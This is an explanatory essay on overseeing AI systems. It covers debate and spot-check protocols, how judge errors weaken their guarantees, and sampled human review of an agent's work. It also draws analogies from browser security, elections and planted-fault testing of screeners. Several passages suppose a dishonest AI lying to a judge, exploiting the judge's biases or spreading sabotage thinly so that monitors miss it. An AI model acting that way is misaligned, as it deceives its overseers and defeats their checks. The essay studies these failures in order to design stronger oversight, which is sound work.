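An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer its sub-claims correctly can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1/256. An Alice who often lies earns less on average against a suitably trained Bob, whether or not her arguments are stable. Developers can therefore tell from her average reward whether the training has worked. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, so developers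 should treat the question as unanswered.

The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026, so anyone citing the theorem in a guarantee should use the corrected version.

### Which arguments are stable, and whether training finds them

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which describes the original version, says that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports a claim. It leaves open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. The ten reassuring papers that relied on one theory would look like independent evidence to someone who hadn't noticed the shared theory.

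Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty was always telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can be sound without doing so if it rejects both. She also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. The later paper suggests having a computer check mathematical sub-claims in Lean and using debate for the rest.

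Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving said in the same discussion that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Even if Alice and Bob have equal knowledge, the proven limit on the computing Bob needs grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, so the theorem is useful only when a claim is split into a few parts.

The guarantee also treats the judge's answer in the last round as the truth. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people reliably rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, so she could exploit that bias. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said it can make the answer unsafe even if a judge evaluates every branch of the argument. His example was safety research, where people like to be optimistic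 about new schemes.

Training may not produce the behaviour that the theorem describes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained an Alice and a Bob on questions about long passages, with larger language models in place of the human judge. They report that the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into uninformative play. The debaters were copies of a model with only about one billion parameters, and the training ran for at most 100 rounds, so the result is weak evidence about the behaviour of much more capable models. Guan and Hou argue that model size isn't the only cause, because training won't necessarily find a strategy just because it is optimal in theory.

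### Rejecting arguments that hinge on a few sub-claims

The protocol that Li and colleagues propose handles the same class of problems with simpler rules:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that the calculation provides, and Alice splits that one.
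4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of picking a lie if he draws one of the 66 at random. If the judge could settle each paper directly, ten draws would miss every lie only about 5% of the time.

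The sensitivity measures how thinly Alice could spread her lies. To calculate it, Bob weights the sub-claims so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight, across all sub-claims, that satisfies this condition. Here he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If he then draws a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in 3.9 chance of picking a lie. The sensitivity, formally called fractional block sensitivity, is the same as the ρ that defines stability.

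In the earlier example where Alice claims the support of only 50 of the 99 papers, the sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses. He can also object to the hidden-factor argument, because its sensitivity is 10.

The judge may not be able to assess a whole paper, so Alice has to split the claim about that paper further. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, a run of the protocol has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false statement if Alice's original claim is false. Sixty-four runs therefore catch a false claim at least 63% of the time, and about 190 runs raise that to 95%. If every split has 99 parts, checking every branch would take 99³ judgements, or about 970,000.

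This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each false claim rather than on average over many questions, and because honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about people's judgement comes from asking them questions. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, such a protocol needs at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time. Doing better would require other information about how the judge reaches answers.

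### What the judge's mistakes do to repeated runs

Li and colleagues assume that the judge's answer to the last sub-claim is correct. An honest Alice then wins every run, so a single loss proves that she lied. But if the judge makes random errors 5% of the time, an honest Alice will win all 190 runs only about once in 17,000 attempts.

Developers could allow some losses, but the protocol would then need many more runs. An honest Alice would lose 5% of runs, while a dishonest one might lose only 6.4%, because most runs would end on true statements. Telling these rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 2,900 runs instead of 190. The developers would also need to know the judge's error rate to well within one percentage point. If fatigue raised that rate from 5% to 6.4%, an honest Alice would lose as often as they expect a dishonest one to.

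Systematic errors do less damage here than in a debate that depends on one step. If the judge reliably approves five of Alice's 17 false claims about papers, the chance of catching her in one draw falls from 17 in 66 to 12 in 66. She is certain to escape only if the judge approves all 17. This protection comes from the structure of the argument, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of it remains at greater depth.

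Stability gives only a weak limit on how far mistakes can spread. If each answer at the bottom has a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion after three levels with a ρ of 4 could be wrong with probability up to 64δ. To guarantee a risk below 10%, δ would have to be below 0.16%. Randomly scattered mistakes would usually do less harm than this worst case, but even the careful ballot checkers missed about 1% of changes, which is well above 0.16%.

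A dishonest Bob could also ignore the prescribed probabilities and, when Alice is honest, keep choosing a true sub-claim that the judge will wrongly reject. Developers could prevent this by having trusted software draw the sub-claim instead, since the draw doesn't depend on knowing which sub-claims are false.

### Spot checks without a second debater

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of them honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the second system with spot checks. One system, the prover, does the work and has to convince a verifier that has far less computing power.

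This can't work for every task. If the result depends on every one of a million human judgements, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, which means that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers it uses are wrong. In their simplest protocol for such computations:

1. The prover does the whole task and records every question for the judge, with an answer to each.
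2. The prover sends the verifier a short code calculated from the record. The code commits the prover to the record, because any later change to an entry would no longer match it.
3. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that a record matching the code leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them and puts those questions to the judge. The verifier accepts only if every answer matches the record.

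If ε is 10%, the verifier makes 20 checks. False answers can't change the result if they make up less than 10% of the record. If they make up more, all 20 checks miss them at most 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. Making 44 checks reduces that to about 1%.

The prover can't choose what to ask the judge, because the verifier already has a description of the procedure. This removes much of the debaters' freedom to look for strange questions. But someone has to write the procedure down, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks for which nobody knows how to do that. Those tasks may include much of the research people want from advanced AI.

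This version is also secure only against a prover that can't break the cryptography. They give another version without this condition, but it requires more communication and more work from the verifier. They also show that, in a different setting, one check is enough if a simple polynomial formula generates all the oracle's answers. Some databases might meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect human judgement to meet it.

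### When honest work fails the checks

Like Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues prove completeness for an oracle that never makes mistakes. Suppose the prover's record is entirely correct, but the judge makes random errors on 5% of questions. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 checks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The verifier would therefore reject honest work 64% of the time. Increasing the number of checks to 44 would catch more dishonest provers but would also reject about 90% of honest ones. The acceptance rule tolerates no wrong answers, even though the computation may be robust enough to tolerate twice as many as this judge gives.

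A more forgiving rule could fix this for random errors. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a correct record will disagree with the judge on 5% of entries. A record with 10% false answers will disagree on

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%.

| Rule | Honest work rejected | Record with 10% false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 checks, no disagreements allowed | 64% | 5% |
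| 20 checks, up to 2 allowed | 8% | 46% |
| 200 checks, up to 17 allowed | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The last rule works well but takes ten times as much of the judge's time as the original. It also isn't part of the published theorem, so a guarantee that used it would need a new proof.

Systematic errors need a different allowance, because the judge will accept the same false answer every time the verifier asks. Suppose the computation tolerates 10% wrong answers, and the judge is reliably wrong on 4% of the questions. Checks won't reveal false answers to those questions, so they have to keep other false answers below 6%. The same formula gives 2/0.06, or about 34 checks. If the judge is reliably wrong on 10% of the questions, no number of checks is enough.

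Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but leave formalising this to future work. These methods would help with random errors. But in the earlier example, where half of a judge's 20% error rate came from questions that fool everyone, even an unlimited panel was wrong on 10% of questions, which would be enough to use up the whole tolerance.

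### Which design covers which errors

Three of the four designs have full proofs that they protect against false statements by an AI system, but these proofs assume that the judge answers correctly. Only Irving's design allows for systematic errors by the judge, and it is the least developed.

| Design | False statements by an AI system | The judge's own errors | What it rejects or can't handle |
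|---|---|---|---|
| Bob overrules the judge | Covered if the debaters have unlimited computing power | Covered up to a fraction ε of the chosen set of questions | True claims without an argument that survives Bob's replacements |
| Prover-estimator debate | Covered on average | Not covered | True claims without a stable argument |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit | Covered for each claim, given enough runs | Not covered | True claims whose arguments all exceed the limit |
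| One prover with spot checks | Covered, with no second debater | Not covered, and random errors can make honest work fail | Computations that aren't robust, and tasks without a written procedure |

Spot checks are probably the best starting point for a long task with a known procedure, such as checking thousands of contract clauses against a list of requirements, provided a few wrong answers wouldn't change the result. They don't need an honest opponent, and the prover can't choose the questions. When nobody can write the procedure in advance, the protocol with a sensitivity limit is a better choice than prover-estimator debate because it handles the same problems with a stronger guarantee. In both cases, developers should reserve part of the error tolerance for the judge's systematic errors and replace any rule that lets one unfavourable answer decide the outcome.

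These designs do little for an engineer like Mira, who approves one command at a time. Whether each command runs depends on her answer alone, so no other answers can outweigh a mistake.

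## Removing the person from the decision, or using many people as an alarm

Security designers long depended on one user's decision at a browser warning or a login page, much as the company relies on Mira's approval. Once they had improved training and wording as far as they could, designers began to take the decision away from the user. Cranor gives the early example of antivirus software, which used to ask the user what to do about every virus it found. By 2008, many programs repaired or isolated the file without asking. She also notes that experts on warnings treat them as a last resort, for hazards that designers can't remove.

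### Browsers that don't offer the choice

In April 2018, attackers diverted internet traffic for about two hours, so that people trying to visit MyEtherWallet, a website for managing cryptocurrency, reached a fake copy. The copy had no valid certificate, so browsers showed a warning. According to *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (Grooten, 2018), several people apparently clicked through the warning, and the thieves took about $150,000.

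Grooten points out that strict transport security would have stopped users from ignoring the warning. Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, define how it works:

1. The browser connects to a site securely, with no certificate errors. The site's reply tells the browser to use only secure connections for a set period, such as a year.
2. The browser stores the site's name and the expiry date.
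3. Until that date, the browser turns every insecure link to the site into a secure one before sending anything.
4. If it finds any fault in the certificate, it ends the connection and shows an error page with no button to continue.

The user can only wait and try again.

The rule prevents some people from reaching a genuine site. Google found that 20% of these errors came from computers with the wrong time, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*. The rule also doesn't protect the first visit unless the browser came with the site already on its list, and it does nothing about a fake site at a different address.

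The automatic check can also fail. *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* explains that attackers who divert a site's traffic can deceive the organisations that issue certificates into giving them a valid one, so the browser has no fault to detect. Grooten reports that attackers obtained a certificate this way in an earlier attack on the security firm Fox-IT.

The equivalent for an AI agent is a gate that blocks certain commands, such as deleting a table that has no recent backup, and gives Mira no "approve" button for them. This works only for harms that someone can describe in advance. If the company adds an emergency override, people can click through again.

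Automating most cases also makes the remaining warnings more useful. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening any public site without encryption. In 2015, when only 30–45% of page loads were encrypted, people would have seen this warning constantly. By about 2020 the share was 95–99%, and in a later trial the median user saw less than one warning a week. A company could likewise automate routine approvals before it asks engineers about the rest.

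### Passkeys, key logs and typed numbers

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys that work at only one web address:

1. When Ana registers with her bank, her phone creates a private key, stores it under the bank's address and sends the bank the matching public key.
2. When she logs in, the bank sends a fresh random number.
3. The browser tells the phone which address it is really connected to. The phone finds the key for that address, asks Ana for a fingerprint or PIN, and signs the number and the address together.
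4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

If Ana visits a convincing copy of the site at another address, her phone has no key for that address. She doesn't need to spot the fake, because she has no password to type into it.

Physical security keys use the same binding. Google began requiring its staff to use them in early 2017, and by July 2018 none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing, the company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018). The figure is self-reported and has no comparison group, but it is much better than the result of training in the healthcare trial by Ho and colleagues. Google's staff may have clicked on just as many bad links as before, but the keys prevented those clicks from giving attackers a login.

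A company can bind an agent's access in a similar way, with a credential that works only on the test database. A command to the live database would then fail even if Mira approved it. But the binding limits only where the agent can act. An agent with proper access to the customer table can still delete the wrong customers' records, just as Ana can log in to her real bank and send money to a fraudster.

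Key transparency automates the code comparison that Ana and Ben were supposed to make. The messaging service publishes every user's public key in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Ana's phone checks that the key it receives for Ben is in the log, and Ben's phone checks that the log lists his real key. If the service gives Ana a false key, her phone detects it if it's missing from the log, and Ben's phone detects it if it's listed there. Independent auditors check that everyone sees the same log. WhatsApp introduced such a system in 2023. Because software compares every digit, it detects near-matches, which fooled people 44% of the time, as easily as cruder fakes.

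However, Ben's phone may detect the false key only after Ana has used it, and Ben then has to act on the alert. The AI equivalent is a log that compares each command that ran with the one Mira approved, which would reveal whether someone had swapped the command after approval. It wouldn't have helped Bybit, whose signers approved the harmful transaction itself.

Number matching keeps the person in the decision but makes it harder to approve a login by reflex. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password triggered repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. With number matching, the login screen shows a short number that the user has to type into the phone. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number. Microsoft made number matching compulsory in its authenticator app in 2023.

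The code that Mira types at the gate works the same way, and she can still copy it without reading the command. Users can also type a number that an attacker reads to them over the phone. A better version might ask Mira how many records she expects to delete, show her the command only after she answers, and block it if it would delete a different number. She can answer only if she already knows roughly what the right result looks like.

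### Machine-checked proofs and misstated claims

Proof-checking software can take over a much larger judgement. Suppose an agent writes a program, along with a proof in Lean that the program meets a formal specification. A small trusted part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step. The proof may be a million lines long, but nobody has to read it, and persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel. Mira only has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she meant, which requires reading the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the proof relies on.

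This is a far smaller task than checking the proof, but people do get it wrong. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined a widely used set of competition problems written in both English and Lean, and found that the two versions didn't match for more than half of the problems. Earlier work had reported that AI systems could translate 97% of such problems into Lean and prove 69% of the formal versions, which suggests that about 67% would pass both steps. When the researchers gave credit only for proofs that answered the English question, the best combination of translator and prover scored about 36%. The mismatched statements explained a considerable part of the shortfall.

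The mistake can also come before the translation. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős about writing whole numbers as sums of powers, and Lean checked the proof. The formal statement matched the wording of a version Erdős published in 1997, which allows 1 as a power of any base. A version he published with three co-authors in 1996 excludes small powers and is much harder. The proof was correct, but the harder version remained unsolved.

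A true statement can also leave out something that matters for security. In 2005, researchers proved by hand that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network kept its key secret and confirmed the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, and so decrypt traffic. The attack didn't contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret, the identities were genuine, and the proof didn't cover when a device should install the key.

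Even if an AI system is honest, misstated claims are likely to be overrepresented among the claims it proves, because many of them are too easy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements are accidentally too weak. If an agent proves 90% of those and 10% of the other 950, it produces 45 proofs of the wrong claim and 95 of the right one. So 32% of the proved statements are misstated, compared with 5% of all the statements.

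Developers can test a statement before relying on it. For the sorting program, they could check whether an empty list would pass and, on finding that it would, add a requirement. They could also have two people formalise the same request separately and use the software to prove that the versions are equivalent. That would catch most slips, but two people with the same misconception would write equivalent wrong statements.

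The larger limit is that nobody knows how to state many safety claims formally. Lean can check that a program never writes outside its own folder, but "this research summary isn't misleading" has no accepted formal definition, so claims like that still need a human judge.

### When only some people have to notice

Ordinary tests can also check a claim that is too narrow. In November 2023, voters in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, decided whether two judges should stay in office. A programming error swapped each voter's answers for the two judges on the printed record, so anyone who voted "yes" on one and "no" on the other saw them reversed. *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes* (Walker, 2024) explains that the county's tests missed the error because no test ballot had split its votes. Voters reported the problem to poll workers shortly after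 voting began, according to TNOnline.

For an alarm like this to work, only some of the affected voters have to notice. Bernhard and colleagues, who found that unprompted voters reported 6.6% of altered ballots, built a simple model to estimate how many complaints a successful attack would cause.

Take a contest with a 1% margin in which each polling place has 1,000 voters. The winner leads by an average of 10 votes per polling place. Switching one vote from the winner to the loser closes the gap by two, so the attacker needs about five altered ballots per polling place to go uncorrected. If voters notice and correct a fraction *d* of altered ballots, the attacker has to alter 5/(1 − *d*) of them, and the expected number of complaints is

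*d* × 5/(1 − *d*) = 5*d*/(1 − *d*).

| Share of altered ballots corrected | Ballots the attacker must alter | Expected complaints per polling place |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 |

Complaints rise faster and faster because each correction also forces the attacker to alter another ballot. Raising the rate from 6.6% to 20% adds less than one complaint per polling place, while raising it from 50% to 80% adds fifteen.

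Officials can't treat every complaint as proof of an attack, because some voters misremember their choices or change their minds. *vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system, therefore calls a zero-tolerance policy unworkable, but notes that any tolerance gives an attacker more room. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that in a contest with a 0.5% margin, if officials investigate once 0.1% of voters complain, voters have to correct more than 29% of altered ballots for a successful attack to trigger the investigation. If officials rerun the election only when 1% complain, voters have to correct more than 80%.

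Much lower correction rates are enough if few people use the machines. In Maryland, where most voters mark paper by hand, only 1.8% used them. An attacker there would have to alter a large share of the machine-marked ballots, so a correction rate of 6.7% would lead 1% of the machine users to complain. A company could get a similar benefit by letting an agent make only a small share of the decisions that determine a result.

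In the model, the attacker chooses voters at random. This assumption makes the alarm seem more effective than it is, because real malware could target people who are less likely to notice a change, such as those using large text or audio.

### Can an alarm that doesn't restore the result be useful?

Election researchers disagree about how useful such an alarm is. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials can make even weak detection useful by combining reports across a county. Voters who find an error usually ask for a new ballot, and poll workers can count these requests while voting continues. If 1% of voters normally ask for a new ballot, a county with 200,000 voters expects 2,000 requests, and about 74 more would be a statistical warning sign. Even if only 10% of affected voters noticed the error, an attacker could change the margin by only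 about 0.74 percentage points before requests reached that level. With 1.2 million voters the limit falls to 0.3 points, but with 9,000 it rises to about 3.6.

Wallach also proposes live audits, in which officials use the machines during the election as if they were voters, check the printouts and then discard them. If a machine alters 1% of ballots at random, 300 audits have about a 95% chance of catching it, however many people vote. One altered printout is enough, because the auditors have a record of what they entered.

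Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) reply in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that a voter's complaint proves nothing to anyone else, because voting is secret and nobody else saw what the voter touched on the screen. If malware alters 5% of ballots, 10% of voters check carefully, and half of the careful checkers with altered ballots notice, one voter in 400 complains. If officials cancelled elections at that rate of complaints, a few dishonest voters could cancel any election by lying. If officials investigated instead, they might find malware, but they could never prove there was none.

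Appel and colleagues therefore want voting systems to have two properties. A system is "contestable" if it can always produce public evidence when software has made the outcome wrong. It is "defensible" if it can produce convincing public evidence when the outcome is right, even if some of the software failed. They argue that the ballot-marking devices on the market have neither property.

They also doubt Wallach's methods for detecting an attack. Suppose an attack raises the rate of spoiled ballots from 1% to 1.3%. Even if officials knew both rates exactly, they would need about 28,300 votes to keep the risks of a false alarm and a missed attack at 1% each. In practice the normal rate varies between elections. Malware might also recognise auditors by how quickly they vote or which settings they use, and behave correctly for them. Wallach thinks officials could imitate real voters well enough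 by using data from past elections, and calls this a tractable engineering problem.

Live audits answer the objection about proof, at least in principle, because other people can witness what the auditor enters. Appel and colleagues concede that testing might make the machines contestable if there is enough of it and it is varied enough. Wallach's case is weaker for small contests. In his example of a city election within a large county, 300 countywide audits would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of 2,000 altered ballots.

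Neither side thinks an alarm can recover the lost votes. Wallach accepts that once a machine has altered a vote, nobody can tell what the voter wanted. He would hold the election again after a serious attack, as after a hurricane, and expects that prospect to deter attackers. Appel and colleagues object that a second election is expensive, may attract different voters and could go wrong in the same way if it uses the same machines. They prefer hand-marked ballots for most voters, because officials can recount the paper if the counting software fails.

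*No Simple Answers* (Adler, 2022) recommends having a plan before an alarm is raised, including paper ballots to replace the machines and a procedure for taking suspicious machines out of service. Northampton shows why records matter too. Officials there could stand by the count because the machines counted votes from a barcode, which had printed correctly. But when Walker and colleagues asked for the records of the county's tests, more than 150 documents or sets of documents were missing. On one checklist, an inspector had answered "no" to every question, including whether the totals matched, and nobody could tell which machine the checklist described.

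### Sampled review of AI outputs

Companies can use human reviewers as an alarm by having them check a sample of an agent's work. Suppose an agent makes thousands of changes a month, and reviewers look at 10% of them and catch 20% of the bad ones they see. Each bad change then has a 2% chance of being caught. If sabotage requires 50 bad changes, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

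If one bad change is enough to cause serious damage, the chance of catching it is only 2%. Sampled review therefore depends on the low-stakes condition, which is that a few bad decisions can do only limited damage.

Unlike election officials, an AI company doesn't have to keep the "ballot" secret, so it can record the task, the agent's output and what the reviewer saw. A second person can then check whether a complaint is justified, as long as the agent can't alter the records.

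Having an expert check the flags greatly reduces the number of reviews the company needs. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are bad, and reviewers flag 20% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. A company that only counts flags has to distinguish a flag rate of 2.18% from the 2% expected from an honest agent. It needs about 137,000 reviews to keep the risks of a false alarm and a missed problem at 1% each. If an expert can reliably settle each flag, one confirmed fault is enough, and about 2,300 reviews give a 99% chance of finding one. The expert would have to examine only about 50 flags.

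That advantage disappears when experts can't settle the question. If one reviewer thinks a safety study omitted an important result and another thinks the omission was reasonable, the company, much like an official hearing voters' complaints, can count the objections but can't tell which are right.

A confirmed fault also casts doubt on the work nobody sampled. In the example with a 2% chance of catching each bad change, reviewers catch on average one in every 50, so dozens of other bad changes may have got through before a single alarm. The company has to stop the agent, find out which of its outputs other work has relied on, and undo or redo them. It may be able to restore a database from a backup, and people or a different system can redo a research analysis if the raw data was kept, but the company can't undo the publication of confidential records.

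Reviewing work before it takes effect at least stops the faults that reviewers catch, as when a voter corrects a ballot before casting it. If the review happens afterwards, recovery depends on how soon someone raises the alarm. An agent that makes one bad change a day has about a 55% chance of getting through 30 days without an alarm, so a company that keeps backups for only 30 days will probably have overwritten its last clean copy before anyone notices the problem.

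## Testing the judges before and during use

The example of sampled review assumed that reviewers catch 20% of the bad changes they see. A company can measure the real figure by planting known faults in its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 past mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers.

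For Mira, the engineer who approves an agent's commands, a similar test could work like this:

1. A separate team prepares harmful commands that don't match her tasks. Its job is to fool her, so it studies which faults reviewers have missed before and plants more like them.
2. The team also prepares harmless commands that look just as unusual, to measure how often she rejects good work.
3. The gate mixes these into her real requests. She knows that tests happen, but not when. The gate never runs a planted command, even if she approves it.
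4. The gate records whether she opened the full command and how long she spent on it, and separately whether she rejected it and why.
5. If she approves a planted fault, the gate shows her what she missed.

The fourth step is to separate the faults a judge never looked at from those she looked at but missed. Suppose Mira misses 20 of 100 planted faults, and 15 of those 20 were in requests she never opened. She found 80 of the 85 faults she looked at, or 94%, so the company should work on getting her to open the requests. If she had opened every request and still missed 20 faults, the company would need to give her a clearer display or more time.

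### Why people miss rare faults

Judges have to be tested during real work because people miss more faults when faults are rare. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session and missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed during routine work were found by all six.

The radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had already found the same effect in laboratory volunteers, who searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30%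 when only 1% did.

When targets are rare, people seem to want stronger evidence before they report one and to give up the search sooner. Eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look directly at fewer objects.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people detected more rare targets only when the group inserted bursts of images with many targets and told people whether they had answered correctly. This remedy also increased false alarms.

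### Separating sensitivity from bias

If people miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms, they may just have become more willing to report faults, not better at recognising them. Signal detection theory distinguishes willingness to report from ability to recognise. It assumes that each command seems more or less suspicious to a reviewer, and that she rejects those above some threshold. Harmful commands seem more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap.

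Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that she leans towards approval. If she rejects a share H of harmful commands and a share F of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

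| Reviewer | Harmful commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 60% | 6% | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

B and C miss the same share of harmful commands, but for different reasons. B can tell harmful from harmless as well as A can, but she approves more readily. If the company persuaded her to reject whenever she was in doubt, she could match A's 10% miss rate, but she would then reject 30% of harmless commands. C would have to reject about 69% of harmless commands to reach 10% this way. She needs more knowledge, more time or a better display. A company can't tell which kind of reviewer it has from the refusal rate for dangerous commands alone, such as the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

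The same formulas can measure a debate judge's bias, such as a preference for the longer argument. H is then how often she picks the longer argument when it is right, and F is how often she picks it when it is wrong.

For the radiologists, the formulas give a d′ of 1.37 in routine work and 1.79 in the later session, while c fell from 0.16 to −0.28. With only 50 cancers, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity strongly shifts the criterion but has no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high, but the direction was consistent.

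Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A company should therefore tell Mira about the planted faults she misses, but not confirm every correct approval.

### What planted threats do at airports

Many airports continually test their screeners with fake threats, to measure their performance and keep them alert. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

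Laboratory evidence suggests that planting targets improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that planting reduced misses in which students never looked at the target, but had little effect on misses in which they looked at it and failed to recognise it.

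The benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. When students searched for two kinds but the researchers planted only one kind, the students got no better at finding the other. Planting dangerous deletions might therefore make Mira more alert to deletions without helping her notice a command that leaks data.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. Each volunteer searched half as many real images, along with enough planted ones to raise the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was not clearly better than two readers'. Only seven pairs of first readers took part in each experiment, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

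Evidence from airports themselves is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, but authorities keep most performance data secret.

Frequent planting also changes the behavior a company is trying to measure. If one request in 50 is a planted fault, Mira's score measures how she works when at least one in 50 is bad, so the company can rely on it only while it keeps planting at that rate. Evans and colleagues avoided this by planting so few cases that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the workload. But the small number of cases made their estimate imprecise, because 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 18% to 45%.

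### Tests that judges recognise, and tests that are too easy

Judges may learn to spot the tests instead of real faults. In the 2022 study, 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images from one airport and considered 34% of them unrealistic. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it.

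The effect on scores was smaller than this suggests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that were badly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, but without this flaw the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The system also often placed threats among a few loose items or in simple bags, which mattered more. When the researchers left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

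A company can check whether reviewers recognise its tests by asking them afterwards which requests they think were planted. If they pick out the harmless planted requests more often than chance, they are recognising the tests by something other than the fault. Making the tests hard enough requires an opponent who is trying to get faulty requests past the reviewers.

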